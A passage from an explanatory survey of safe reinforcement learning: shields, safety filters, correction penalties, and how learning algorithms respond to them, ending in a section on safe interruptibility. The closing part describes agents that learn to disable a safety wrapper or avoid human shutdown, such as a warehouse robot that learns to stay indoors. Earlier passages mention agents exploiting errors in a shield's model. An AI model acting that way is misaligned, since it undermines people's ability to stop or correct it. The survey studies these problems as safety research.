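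shortfall × h / (h·h + σ²/1,000)

to the action. Here h is the gradient of the safety estimate with respect to the action, the shortfall is how far the estimate misses its requirement, and σ measures the disagreement among the five networks.

This is the safety layer's formula with a σ term added and the sign reversed, because the aim is to raise a safety estimate instead of lowering a danger signal. The σ term matters mainly when the action has little effect on the estimate. If h·h is 0.00025 and σ is 0.5, the σ term halves the correction, which prevents an extreme command based on an uncertain prediction. The correction is also differentiable, so the policy can learn from it directly.

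The robot stayed up more often than with ordinary training or a filter that looked only one step ahead, both with random noise in its actions and with sudden pushes. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious. The critic had trained on flat ground, where it missed 8% of unsafe cases in a test with strong pushes, and it missed 18% on uneven ground. A critic that misses this many may help a robot that can fall without serious harm, but it couldn't be the only protection against a catastrophe.

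Where engineers know the physics, they can avoid some of these errors. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves a layer called ATACOM, which uses equations for the robot's motion to compensate for movement that would continue without any action. The original version slowed all movement at right angles to a nearby limit, including movement away from it, so an agent that came close struggled to move away again. The new version calculates whether each action would bring the robot closer to a limit and ignores the limits it is moving away from. In simulated control tasks, agents learned significantly faster and sometimes performed better in the end. ATACOM can also use constraints learned from data, but its safety guarantee assumes that both the equations and the constraints are exact.

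*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that needs no such equations. It has the form of a constrained minimisation problem, like the one behind the safety layer, but reinforcement learning sets the problem's parameters. Because this structure is explicit, engineers can check a mathematical condition that ensures lasting safety if it holds. The condition doesn't yet account for uncertainty about how the system behaves.

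## When can a wrapper guarantee that no unsafe action is executed?

A wrapper can guarantee safety if it works from a correct safety rule and a model that covers everything the environment can do. A shield is computed over every state of the model, usually before training starts, whereas the Blocker and the safety layer learn from examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted this method to learning agents from earlier work on enforcing rules in running systems.

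### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

The designer first writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its operators include G ("always") and X ("at the next step"). Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

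The rule against running dry is G(level > 0). The timing rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the next two seconds as well.

A standard algorithm turns the rule into an automaton, a machine that reads events one at a time and stores just enough information to detect a violation. For the tank, it has to store the valve's setting and how long ago it last changed. The designer then adds a coarse model of the environment, in which up to 1 litre per second flows out of the tank, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The model can leave out the heater's energy use, which doesn't affect safety.

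The rule and the model define a game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment can respond in any way the model permits, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. A state is winning if the agent can follow the rule forever from there, whatever the environment does. The winning region is the set of all winning states, and the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the agent in it.

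The tank's game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none out. The level could rise from 93 to 99 litres, which is allowed, but from 94 it could reach 100, which is not.

### Braking before a cliff

The algorithm finds the winning region by working backwards from the violation. Suppose a car is driving towards a cliff on a road of tiles. Each second, it can slow down by 1 tile per second, keep its speed, or speed up by 1, and it then moves at the new speed.

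The algorithm first marks the states where even braking takes the car over the edge within a second. These are speed 3 with 0 or 1 tile left, because a braking car still moves 2 tiles, and speed 2 with no tiles left. The next round adds speed 3 with 2 tiles left, because braking from there leads to speed 2 with no tiles left. At speed 3 with 3 tiles left, the car can move 2 tiles, then 1, and then stop. In general, a car at speed v needs v(v−1)/2 tiles to stop.

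At speed 3 with 6 tiles left, the shield forbids accelerating, which would leave the car at speed 4 with 2 tiles when it needs 6 to stop. The shield still allows the car to keep the same speed, which leaves exactly the 3 tiles it needs to stop. After that, the shield allows only braking.

Now suppose the road is slippery, so a moving car may slide one tile further in any second. The game has to assume it slides every second, so a car at speed 3 needs 5 tiles to stop instead of 3. With 6 tiles left, the shield now allows only braking.

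The 2025 overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that this backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game. Current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Designers can shrink the model by removing features that don't matter for safety, such as a delivery drone's destination.

### Offering safe actions or correcting the chosen one

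A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. Some versions of PPO and deep Q-learning can accept such a list. A post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This works with any learning algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished training. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

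Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. The shield always leaves the agent at least one action, because every winning state has an action that leads to another winning state. It also blocks no more than it has to, because after any blocked action, the agent would risk a violation in some environment that fits the model, whatever it did next.

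Shielded agents broke none of the rules in tests on grid worlds, a driving simulation, a water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The reported computing times were about two seconds or less. In Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, with no effect on the agent's performance. However, the shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator, so the test did not include real sensor errors.

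### Safe sets for continuous systems

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states and can't be modeled exactly as a finite game. Control engineers instead look for a controlled-invariant set, which is a set of states where, in each state, some action keeps the system inside the set whatever happens. If the set contains no failure states, a system that starts inside it can stay safe forever.

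For the loading-dock robot on a dry floor, one such set contains all states where the robot, moving at speed v, is at least its stopping distance of v²/2 metres from the drop. The safety layer makes no such check, so it can approve an action that keeps the next signal within its limit but leaves no safe action afterwards.

Engineers use several types of filter to keep a system inside a safe set:

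- **Predictive filters** use a model to check for a way out. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre, such as braking. If the robot reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still, the action passes. Otherwise the filter executes the backup.
- **Barrier-function filters** use a function h that is zero at the edge of a known safe set and positive inside it. The filter changes the action as little as possible while keeping h from falling too fast, for example by requiring h(s′) ≥ 0.8h(s). If h is the distance to a wall, a robot 10 metres away may move at most 2 metres closer in one step and 1.6 metres in the next.
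- **Reachability filters** compute the largest controlled-invariant set by working backwards from failures, as in the cliff example. They intervene only if an action could take the system out of that set.

Exact reachability calculations become impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). For larger systems, engineers approximate the safe set with a neural network, which can make mistakes like any other learned filter.

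### What a perfect filter guarantees

Oh and colleagues call an action safe if every state it could lead to lies in the largest controlled-invariant set. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. They prove three results for an agent that trains behind such a filter:

1. **Training is safe.** No failure occurs, whatever the learning algorithm does.
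2. **Convergence results carry over.** If an algorithm provably converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards, it also converges behind the filter, under the same conditions on exploration and step sizes.
3. **The filter doesn't lower the best achievable return.** If a policy comes within ε of the best return possible behind the filter, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best policy that never fails.

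The system stays safe at every step because each executed action keeps it inside the safe set. A fixed filter and its environment together form an ordinary MDP, so the learning algorithm's convergence guarantees still hold, as they do with Abel and colleagues' pruning.

The last result holds because the filter leaves every safe action available and adds no new ones. Suppose a state has two safe actions, with long-run values of 5 and 7, and an unsafe action that would be worth 20. The filter replaces the unsafe action with the one worth 5. The agent's choices are now worth 5, 7 and 5, so the best one is worth 7, the same as the best safe action. This is true in every state, so the optimal values are equal.

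The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every training episode starts inside the safe set. Rewards must be bounded, and the environment, rewards and filter must not change over time. The filter also has to stay on after training, because the agent may still propose unsafe actions. The theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes.

### Zero violations in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested this approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In one task, a car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a walled square. The agent learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that encourages varied actions.

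One experiment compared two filters with the same learned backup policy. The value-based filter used a neural network to estimate whether the car was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and checked whether the car could come to a stop.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in five runs of each task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either unfiltered SAC or Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which keeps the expected cost within a limit. With either filter, the agent's final return matched or exceeded those of both unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster and scored higher than the others.

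The zero violations depended on accurate forecasts, which are much easier to get in a simulated benchmark than on a real robot. The backup policy also needed 2 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the goal task. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The rollout-based filter, for example, rejects an action if its backup policy can't stop the car in time, even if a better one could. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the high returns, though they are encouraging.

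### Why an exact model leaves no misses, and a wrong one can

A shield's calculation covers every state and action in the model. If the model and the safety rule are correct, there is no unsafe action that the shield fails to block, however long the agent explores and however much reward such an action would bring.

If the model is wrong, the shield may again miss unsafe actions. Suppose engineers computed the cliff shield for a dry road, but the road is slippery. At speed 3 with 6 tiles left, the shield lets the car keep its speed. The car slides and moves 4 tiles instead of 3, leaving 2. Even if it brakes now and never slides again, it will move 2 tiles and then 1 more, going over the edge.

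The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues does not cover this case. If the environment does something the model rules out, the agent automatically wins their game, and the shield gives no guarantee from then on. A learning agent could learn to exploit such an error in the model, as the Road Runner agent did with the Blocker. If driving fast near the edge earned extra reward and slides were rare, the agent would learn to drive fast there more often.

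Including events that never happen in a wrapper's model reduces reward somewhat but doesn't make the wrapper miss unsafe actions. Pranger and Könighofer tested a shield on a grid with an opponent that followed a fixed patrol route, although they modeled it as making the worst possible moves. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while the unshielded agent was still getting caught at the end of training.

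The rule and the sensors also have to be right. A shield whose rule covers only walls won't protect pedestrians. Pranger and Könighofer's tool generally relies on a user-written function to convert the agent's observations into states of the model, and a mistake in that function could make the shield check the wrong state.

### When some risk is unavoidable

If the car could slide any distance, a wrapper could guarantee safety only by keeping it parked. Probabilistic shields therefore typically allow an action if the probability of harm is below a small threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

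*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that these small risks can add up. Suppose the limit is 10% over four steps, and an action carries a 6% risk each time. The shield allows it at every step, because the agent could still be careful from then on. An agent that takes it four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22%. Pranger and Könighofer's thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 likewise limit the risk of each action but not of a whole trip.

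*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit and also leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm. If the limit on total risk is 50%, a policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms is safe, whichever room it is. To leave all such policies unchanged, the shield has to allow the harmful action in both rooms. But then it also allows a policy that takes the harmful action in both rooms and causes harm every time.

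Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by making the agent commit in advance to how much risk it may take in each possible next state. The agent starts with a risk budget and, with each action, assigns a budget to every possible next state so that the average stays within its current budget. In the coin example, it could assign 1 to heads and 0 to tails, so the shield would allow the harmful action only after heads. They prove that every policy the shield permits stays within the total limit and that, under mild conditions, the shield permits a policy that earns about as much reward as the best safe one.

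### Shields learned from data

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also drop the assumption that the designer knows the probabilities in the model. They use samples to estimate a range for each probability, and compute the shield for the worst case within those ranges. In their tests, the ranges were wide enough to contain all the true values with 95% confidence. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar approach for a fixed dataset.

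The ranges are very wide when data are scarce. If a model has 1,000 possible transitions and one of them never occurs in 10 trials, the upper limit on its probability under their formula is still 65%. After 20,000 trials without an occurrence, the limit is 0.05%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state, in a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pac-Man. Whenever there were enough data to build a shield, it met the safety requirement. Rewards were low with few samples, but approached those of a shield with the exact model as the number of samples grew. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the safety requirement with small and moderate samples, though they often earned high rewards.

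The tests used three runs and measured safety over 15 episodes, so the main evidence for these shields is the proof. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including dangerous ones, which is harmless only in a simulator. At 95% confidence, there is still up to a 5% chance that some range is wrong, and the agent could exploit that error.

For continuous states, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues' *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) estimates a set of states where the agent can stay safe for a given number of steps with high probability. Certifying the set requires data that wasn't used to find it, because the search could otherwise select a set that looks safe only by chance.

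Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on a version of Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. With the shield, the number of training runs without a violation rose from 9 out of 30 to all 30, both for a deep Q-learning agent and for one that used SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for deep Q-learning but fell from 23 to 20 for SARSA. The researchers suggest that the shield sometimes blocked the large swings the car needs.

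### Safety against exploration

The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* learns the shield while the agent trains. It starts with a list of possible transitions but no probabilities, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The agent takes a random, unshielded action on 5% of steps so that it keeps collecting data even when the shield is cautious. These unshielded actions mean the method can't guarantee safety during training. But when the shield also restricted the random actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five tasks.

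One of these tasks rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. The figures below describe the policy at the end of training, averaged over 100 runs.

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Learned, looks 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Learned, looks 25 steps ahead | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| Learned, looks 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
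| Learned, looks 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| Exact model, looks 100 steps ahead | 19.86 | 4.5% |

Looking further ahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward. With the same lookahead, the agent earned more than twice as much reward using the shield with the exact model as it did using the learned shield, at nearly the same risk. Most of the reward lost at that setting was therefore due to not knowing the probabilities rather than to safety itself.

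In another task, the agent chose between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but with a risk of slipping. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe.

Changing the shield during training also violates a condition of Oh and colleagues' theorem. In three of the five tasks, including the gravity well, updating the shield lowered the agent's reward until its policy adapted.

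## What does an agent learn when its actions are corrected?

An agent may learn to propose safe actions, or it may keep proposing unsafe ones and leave the filter to correct them. The outcome depends largely on whether the agent's training data records the proposed action or the corrected one, and on whether a correction reduces its reward. This is true even if the filter never makes a mistake.

### Four ways to record one step

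*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of record. In the loading-dock example, the wrapper makes the robot stand still when it proposes to roll over the edge, and the reward is −1. Suppose the robot uses Q-learning with a step size of 0.1, every entry in its Q-table starts at 0, and the penalty for a corrected proposal, if there is one, is 10. After this step, the table contains the following entries.

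| What the agent records | Rolling over the edge | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, actual reward | −0.1 | 0 |
| Proposed action, reward minus penalty | −1.1 | 0 |
| Executed action, actual reward | 0 | −0.1 |
| Proposed action with penalty, and executed action without | −1.1 | −0.1 |

With the first record, the robot eventually learns that proposing the edge is exactly as good as standing still, which is correct as long as the filter is on.

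If the robot records only the executed action, the entry for the edge stays at 0 because that move never executes. The entries for the harmless moves fall below 0 as the robot tries them, so it keeps proposing the edge. The 0 also distorts the rest of the table, because Q-learning values a tile by its highest entry and so overvalues tiles beside the drop. Krasowski and colleagues describe a fix for agents that choose from a list of safe actions, which is to take the maximum over only those actions.

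Recording executed actions causes a further problem for on-policy methods, which assume that actions appear in the records as often as the policy chooses them. Suppose the policy proposes the edge 90% of the time and standing still 2% of the time. If the wrapper replaces the edge with standing still, the records show standing still 92% of the time. Suppose also that every action leads to the same return of −10, so there is nothing to learn. REINFORCE's updates cancel out on average if the records contain the proposed actions, but with executed actions they make standing still less likely and the edge more likely. Actor-critic methods can remove this error by subtracting the average return, but the mismatch still biases their updates when returns differ between actions.

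### Replacing, projecting or masking

The type of correction also matters, and Krasowski and colleagues compared three. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that may be unrelated to it, such as a random safe action or a backup controller's choice. Projection, like the safety layer, picks the nearest safe action. Masking, like a preemptive shield, offers the agent only safe actions. For continuous actions, they implemented masking by shrinking the whole action range to fit the safe range. For example, if actions range from -1 to 1 and the safe range is -0.5 to 0.5, a proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.4.

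They tested all three on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, the latter of which had to hold its position, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. The filters used the same precomputed set of safe states, and none of the protected agents left it. On the quadrotor, three of the five unprotected agents still had violation rates of about 95% after training.

Replacement earned the most reward on average across the algorithms and needed fewer corrections than projection. The table below gives the share of steps that the filter corrected on the quadrotor after training. It covers PPO, which is on-policy, and TD3, an off-policy refinement of DDPG.

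| Record | PPO, random replacement | PPO, projection | TD3, random replacement | TD3, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 23% | 47% | 12% | 26% |
| Proposed action with penalty | 10% | 44% | 13% | 26% |
| Executed action | 86% | 68% | 7% | 28% |
| Both | 41% | 57% | 6% | 28% |

Recording the executed action greatly harmed PPO, as expected from the mismatch, but hardly harmed TD3. The harm is probably greater with replacement than with projection because a random substitute is further from what the policy would have chosen. Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and the executed action only for off-policy learners. The penalty gave the best average results across the five algorithms, though it made little difference for TD3.

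Projection may need so many corrections because it moves each unsafe action only to the edge of the safe range. The system then often ends up in a state with few safe actions, and several unsafe proposals in a row leave almost none. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection without a solution, so it needed a backup.

Masking gave TD3 its highest reward on the quadrotor, but PPO with continuous actions did about as badly with masking as when it recorded executed actions. The shrinking method requires the safe range to be a box centred on the full range, so it can exclude many safe actions.

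### The filter in the environment or in the policy

With projection, designers can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent learns about corrections only from their results. Or they can make the filter the last step of the policy and calculate how each change to the proposed action would change the executed one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* compares the two approaches.

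The difference shows up in how an actor-critic method improves a policy that outputs a single action, as DDPG and TD3 do. The critic estimates the return for an action, and the method shifts the policy's action in the direction that raises this estimate. If the filter is in the environment, the critic evaluates the proposed action a:

change in a ∝ slope of Q(s, a)

If the filter is in the policy, the critic evaluates the executed action f(a), and the chain rule adds a factor:

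change in a ∝ (slope of f at a) × (slope of Q at f(a))

The paper proves that the best achievable return is the same in both versions, because any safe policy in one has an equivalent in the other. For some methods, such as A2C, a close relative of A3C, the whole learning process is also identical. A2C has a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates only states, so it doesn't matter whether the filter counts as part of the policy. TD3's critic also evaluates actions, so TD3 can learn different things in the two versions.

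### Why nothing pulls an unsafe proposal back

Suppose only actions up to 0.5 are safe and the best action is 0.3. The wrapper replaces proposals of 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.5, so both earn the same return. This is called action aliasing, and it means that a policy proposing 0.9 gets no signal from the return to move toward 0.7, let alone 0.3.

In both versions, the policy gets no gradient when its proposal is above 0.5. With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic predicts the same return for every proposal above 0.5, so the slope of Q is zero there. With the filter in the policy, the critic assigns a higher value to 0.3 than to 0.5, but the slope of f is zero because a small change to the proposal doesn't change the executed action.

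When an action has several components, only part of the signal disappears. The safety layer executes a = p − λg, where p is the proposal. Adding g to p raises λ by exactly 1, so the executed action stays the same. This is why the proposals (0.5, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3), which differ by g = (0.3, 0.1), gave the same result in the earlier example. A change at right angles to g does alter the executed action. In a corner where two limits apply at once, an agent with a two-component action may receive no signal.

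An inaccurate critic can help, but only when the filter is part of the environment. A neural network that has seen returns on both sides of the limit may not learn a perfectly flat curve, and any remaining slope might point back towards the safe actions. In the other version, the gradient is zero because of the filter's own formula, so the critic's errors can't change it. Masking by shrinking the range avoids aliasing, because different proposals always lead to different actions unless the safe range is a single point.

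### A penalty proportional to the correction

A common remedy is to deduct a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, usually

w × ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

With w = 1, a proposal of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.16 and a proposal of 0.7 incurs 0.04, so the agent again gains by moving towards 0.5. A fixed penalty of 0.1 would be the same for both, so it would help only if exploration sometimes produced a proposal below 0.5, from which the agent could learn that safe proposals avoid the penalty.

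Deducting the penalty from the reward works when the filter is in the environment, but not when it is in the policy, because the critic's signal still passes through the filter, where the slope is zero. An alternative is to bypass the filter and pull each proposal directly towards its executed action. The pull is based only on the current step, and it weakens near the limit. It is 40 times weaker for a proposal of 0.51 than for one of 0.9.

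The paper therefore proposes a penalty critic, a second critic that predicts all future penalties from the proposed action. The policy then also learns to avoid situations that lead to later corrections. In a quadrotor example, the direct pull brought the policy only to the edge of the safe range, while the penalty critic brought it inside.

The experiments covered four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a robot past obstacles, and running a building's heat pump and battery. The table shows TD3's average return over seven training runs, with numbers closer to zero being better. For each remedy, it gives the best result from four values of w, so the comparison somewhat favours the remedies.

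| Task | Filter in environment | Same, with penalty | Filter in policy | Same, with direct pull | Same, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Heating and battery | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the filter worked better in the environment than in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the two versions performed similarly. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. With a remedy, the filter in the policy did at least as well as the filter in the environment with a penalty, allowing for the spread between runs. But it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, so the simpler environment version is a sensible starting point.

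The penalty's size strongly affected the results, but fewer corrections didn't always mean better performance. On the quadrotor, the largest penalty cut corrections from 194 to 46 per episode and gave the best return for the version with the filter in the environment. On the pendulum, the same penalty made the return four times worse. In the heating task, a medium penalty eliminated corrections but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1.

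In the obstacle task, the largest penalty raised A2C's corrections from 57 to 100 per episode and lowered its return from −19.5 to −56.1. An obstacle always stood between the robot and its goal, so the best route passed close to it. The paper attributes the result to the difficulty of balancing safety against performance in this task, but that doesn't fully explain the increase in corrections.

### Does the agent come to depend on its filter?

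An agent that earns good rewards with the help of corrections may do badly without them. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured this with a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the path, so the quadrotor couldn't follow the path exactly without leaving that area.

The training differed from ordinary PPO in three ways. A predictive filter corrected the agent's actions, and the agent received a penalty proportional to the square of each correction. The third change, called a safe reset, used the filter to choose starting states. A drone can start inside the permitted area but be moving too fast to stay there, so the program drew random starting states until it found one from which the filter could plan a safe flight.

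Combining all three gave the best return and the fewest violations during training. The next table compares this combination with ordinary training. The highest possible return is 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 67% |
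| All three changes, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

The agents with the two smallest correction penalties flew best with the filter but could barely follow the path without it. A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence on average with little loss of performance, although results without the filter varied widely. Every agent still broke some limits when the filter was off, so an agent can keep its full return without a filter and still be unsafe.

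Agents trained without a filter did worse once one was added, partly because they kept pushing against a limit and the filter kept correcting them, which made the flight jerky. Training with the filter reduced the jerkiness. The motor commands of an agent trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 changed less than half as fast as those of an agent trained with neither.

The new method reached 80% of its final return with about a seventh of the training steps that the fastest conventional method needed. Each step took about five times as long to compute, which matters less on a real robot, where flying also takes time. Violations still occurred in 0.2% of steps because the researchers let the filter exceed a limit slightly when it couldn't find a fully safe plan.

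They then tested finished policies on a real Crazyflie, a small drone, flying each policy five times with the filter on. The best policy trained with a filter scored 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 264 for ordinary training and 312 for ordinary training with a penalty for violations. Its score was 20% higher than that of ordinary training, but adding the simple penalty to ordinary training gave most of that improvement.

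The flights don't show that a drone can learn safely in the real world, because all the training took place in simulation. The real filter also had a weaker guarantee than the theory requires, because it allowed only for the average model error plus three standard deviations, which was less than half of the largest error the researchers had measured.

### Learning to do without the filter

Some filters can run only during training, for example because they need too much computing power. Wagener and colleagues designed their wrapper for this case. Their agent's record of an episode ends with a penalty the first time the wrapper blocks an action, so the agent can't earn any reward after that. The drone, by contrast, kept flying and collecting reward after each correction, so Wagener's agent probably has a stronger reason not to rely on its wrapper.

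This design lets them bound the risk of failure when the policy runs without the wrapper. Suppose the penalty has size R and the agent's return in the altered environment is within ε of the best possible. They prove that removing the wrapper then adds at most ε/R to the discounted probability of failure. An agent that often proposed blocked actions would incur many penalties, so its return couldn't be so close to the best.

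If the penalty R is small, the guarantee is useful only when the agent learns a nearly optimal policy. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, returns can reach 100. A policy within 1% of that maximum has ε = 1. The bound on the added failure probability is then 100% with R = 1, which is uninformative, and 1% with R = 100. The larger penalty roughly doubles the bound on how much the wrapper can reduce reward, and it may make learning harder.

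The wrapper must also be safe to begin with. It blocks any action that would raise the probability of failure by more than a threshold η, compared with letting the backup policy act immediately. These increases can add up to η/(1−γ), so even η = 0.001 allows the probability of failure to rise by up to 10 percentage points when γ = 0.99. In simulated robotics tasks, Wagener and colleagues report far fewer violations during training than with standard safe learning methods, and final policies that ran safely without the wrapper.

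### Gradual corrections

Frequent hard corrections can also make learning less stable. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, argue that a sudden switch to a backup controller harms learning in two ways. Aliasing hides the differences between proposals and can bias the critic's estimates. The switch also makes updates noisier, because almost identical proposals have sharply different results when only one of them triggers the filter.

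Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two actions instead:

executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × backup action

The weight λ on the backup action rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. When λ is 0.5, a proposed action of 0.8 and a backup action of 0 give an executed action of 0.4. A small change to the proposal still has half its usual effect, so the policy still receives a signal. The random variation in the agent's actions also shrinks by half, so the agent explores more cautiously near danger.

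AutoSafe bases λ on a formula for the smallest weight that keeps the chance of an unsafe action below a chosen level. Suppose the agent's proposals have an average safety margin of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the backup action has a margin of 0.5. To keep the chance of an unsafe action at 5%, the average margin must be 1.64 standard deviations above zero. The formula gives λ = (0.164 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1 + 0.164) ≈ 0.11, so a slight correction is enough.

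This calculation assumes that the safety margin changes linearly between the two actions, which can be badly wrong. If the agent wants to pass an obstacle on the left and the backup controller would pass it on the right, an equal blend of the two actions drives straight into it. AutoSafe can still use hard checks as a last resort, but the old problem returns whenever they trigger. Cao and colleagues report stable learning in simulated tasks, with safety comparable to that of standard filters. They also trained a real cart to balance a pole.

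### When to penalise, and when to keep the filter

A correction penalty is most useful when safe behaviour and good performance largely coincide, as in keeping a quadrotor steady. Where the best route runs close to a limit, even a moderate penalty can greatly reduce the agent's reward, so it makes sense to start with a small one and compare several sizes. Learned filters are another reason for caution, because penalising corrections makes the unsafe actions they miss relatively more attractive.

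The evidence on penalties is inconsistent, even for the same algorithm on similar tasks. Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty left the share of corrected steps at 26% when they used TD3 with projection on a quadrotor. In the later comparison of filter positions, a penalty cut corrections by three quarters. The first experiment used a fixed penalty and the second a proportional one, which may explain the difference, but the setups also differed in other ways.

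It is also unclear what should replace an unsafe action. When the agent's proposed actions were recorded without a penalty, PPO with continuous actions earned more reward with a backup controller than with random safe actions, but PPO with discrete actions did better with random ones. Krasowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of energy systems in which the backup controller did better.

The case for keeping the filter on after training is much stronger. The drone agents broke limits without it even after training with large penalties for corrections, and the optimality theorem for perfect filters assumes that the filter stays in place. If the filter must be removed, engineers can first run the finished policy in a simulator with the filter logging corrections but not applying them. Each logged correction marks a situation where the policy still depends on the filter.

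## Which learning algorithms adapt to a wrapper, and which ignore it?

Q-learning can learn as if its wrapper did not exist, while SARSA, its on-policy relative, adapts to the wrapper. An agent that adapts may learn to disable the wrapper or to stay where it rarely intervenes. The proofs cover agents whose records contain the executed actions, and they require every action to keep being executed from time to time, but a filter is designed to prevent certain actions from ever being executed.

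### A robot that learns to stay indoors

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, fetching a box is worth only 0.5 on average. It then learns to stay indoors, although its designers gave the outdoor work a larger reward because it was more important.

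An agent is called safely interruptible if people can interrupt it repeatedly and it still learns the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such an agent neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together. It points out that installing a kill switch is easy, but training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it is hard.

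Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, so the executed action comes from a mixture:

executed policy = θI × interruption policy + (1 − θI) × agent's policy

Here I is the probability that the current situation calls for an interruption, for example because a robot is close to a cliff, and θ is the probability that the call takes effect.

### One term in the update

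SARSA updates its table in the same way as Q-learning, except for one term in the target:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action that executes

If an interruption chose a′, SARSA's estimate absorbs the consequences. Q-learning uses the highest entry in the next state, whatever happened there.

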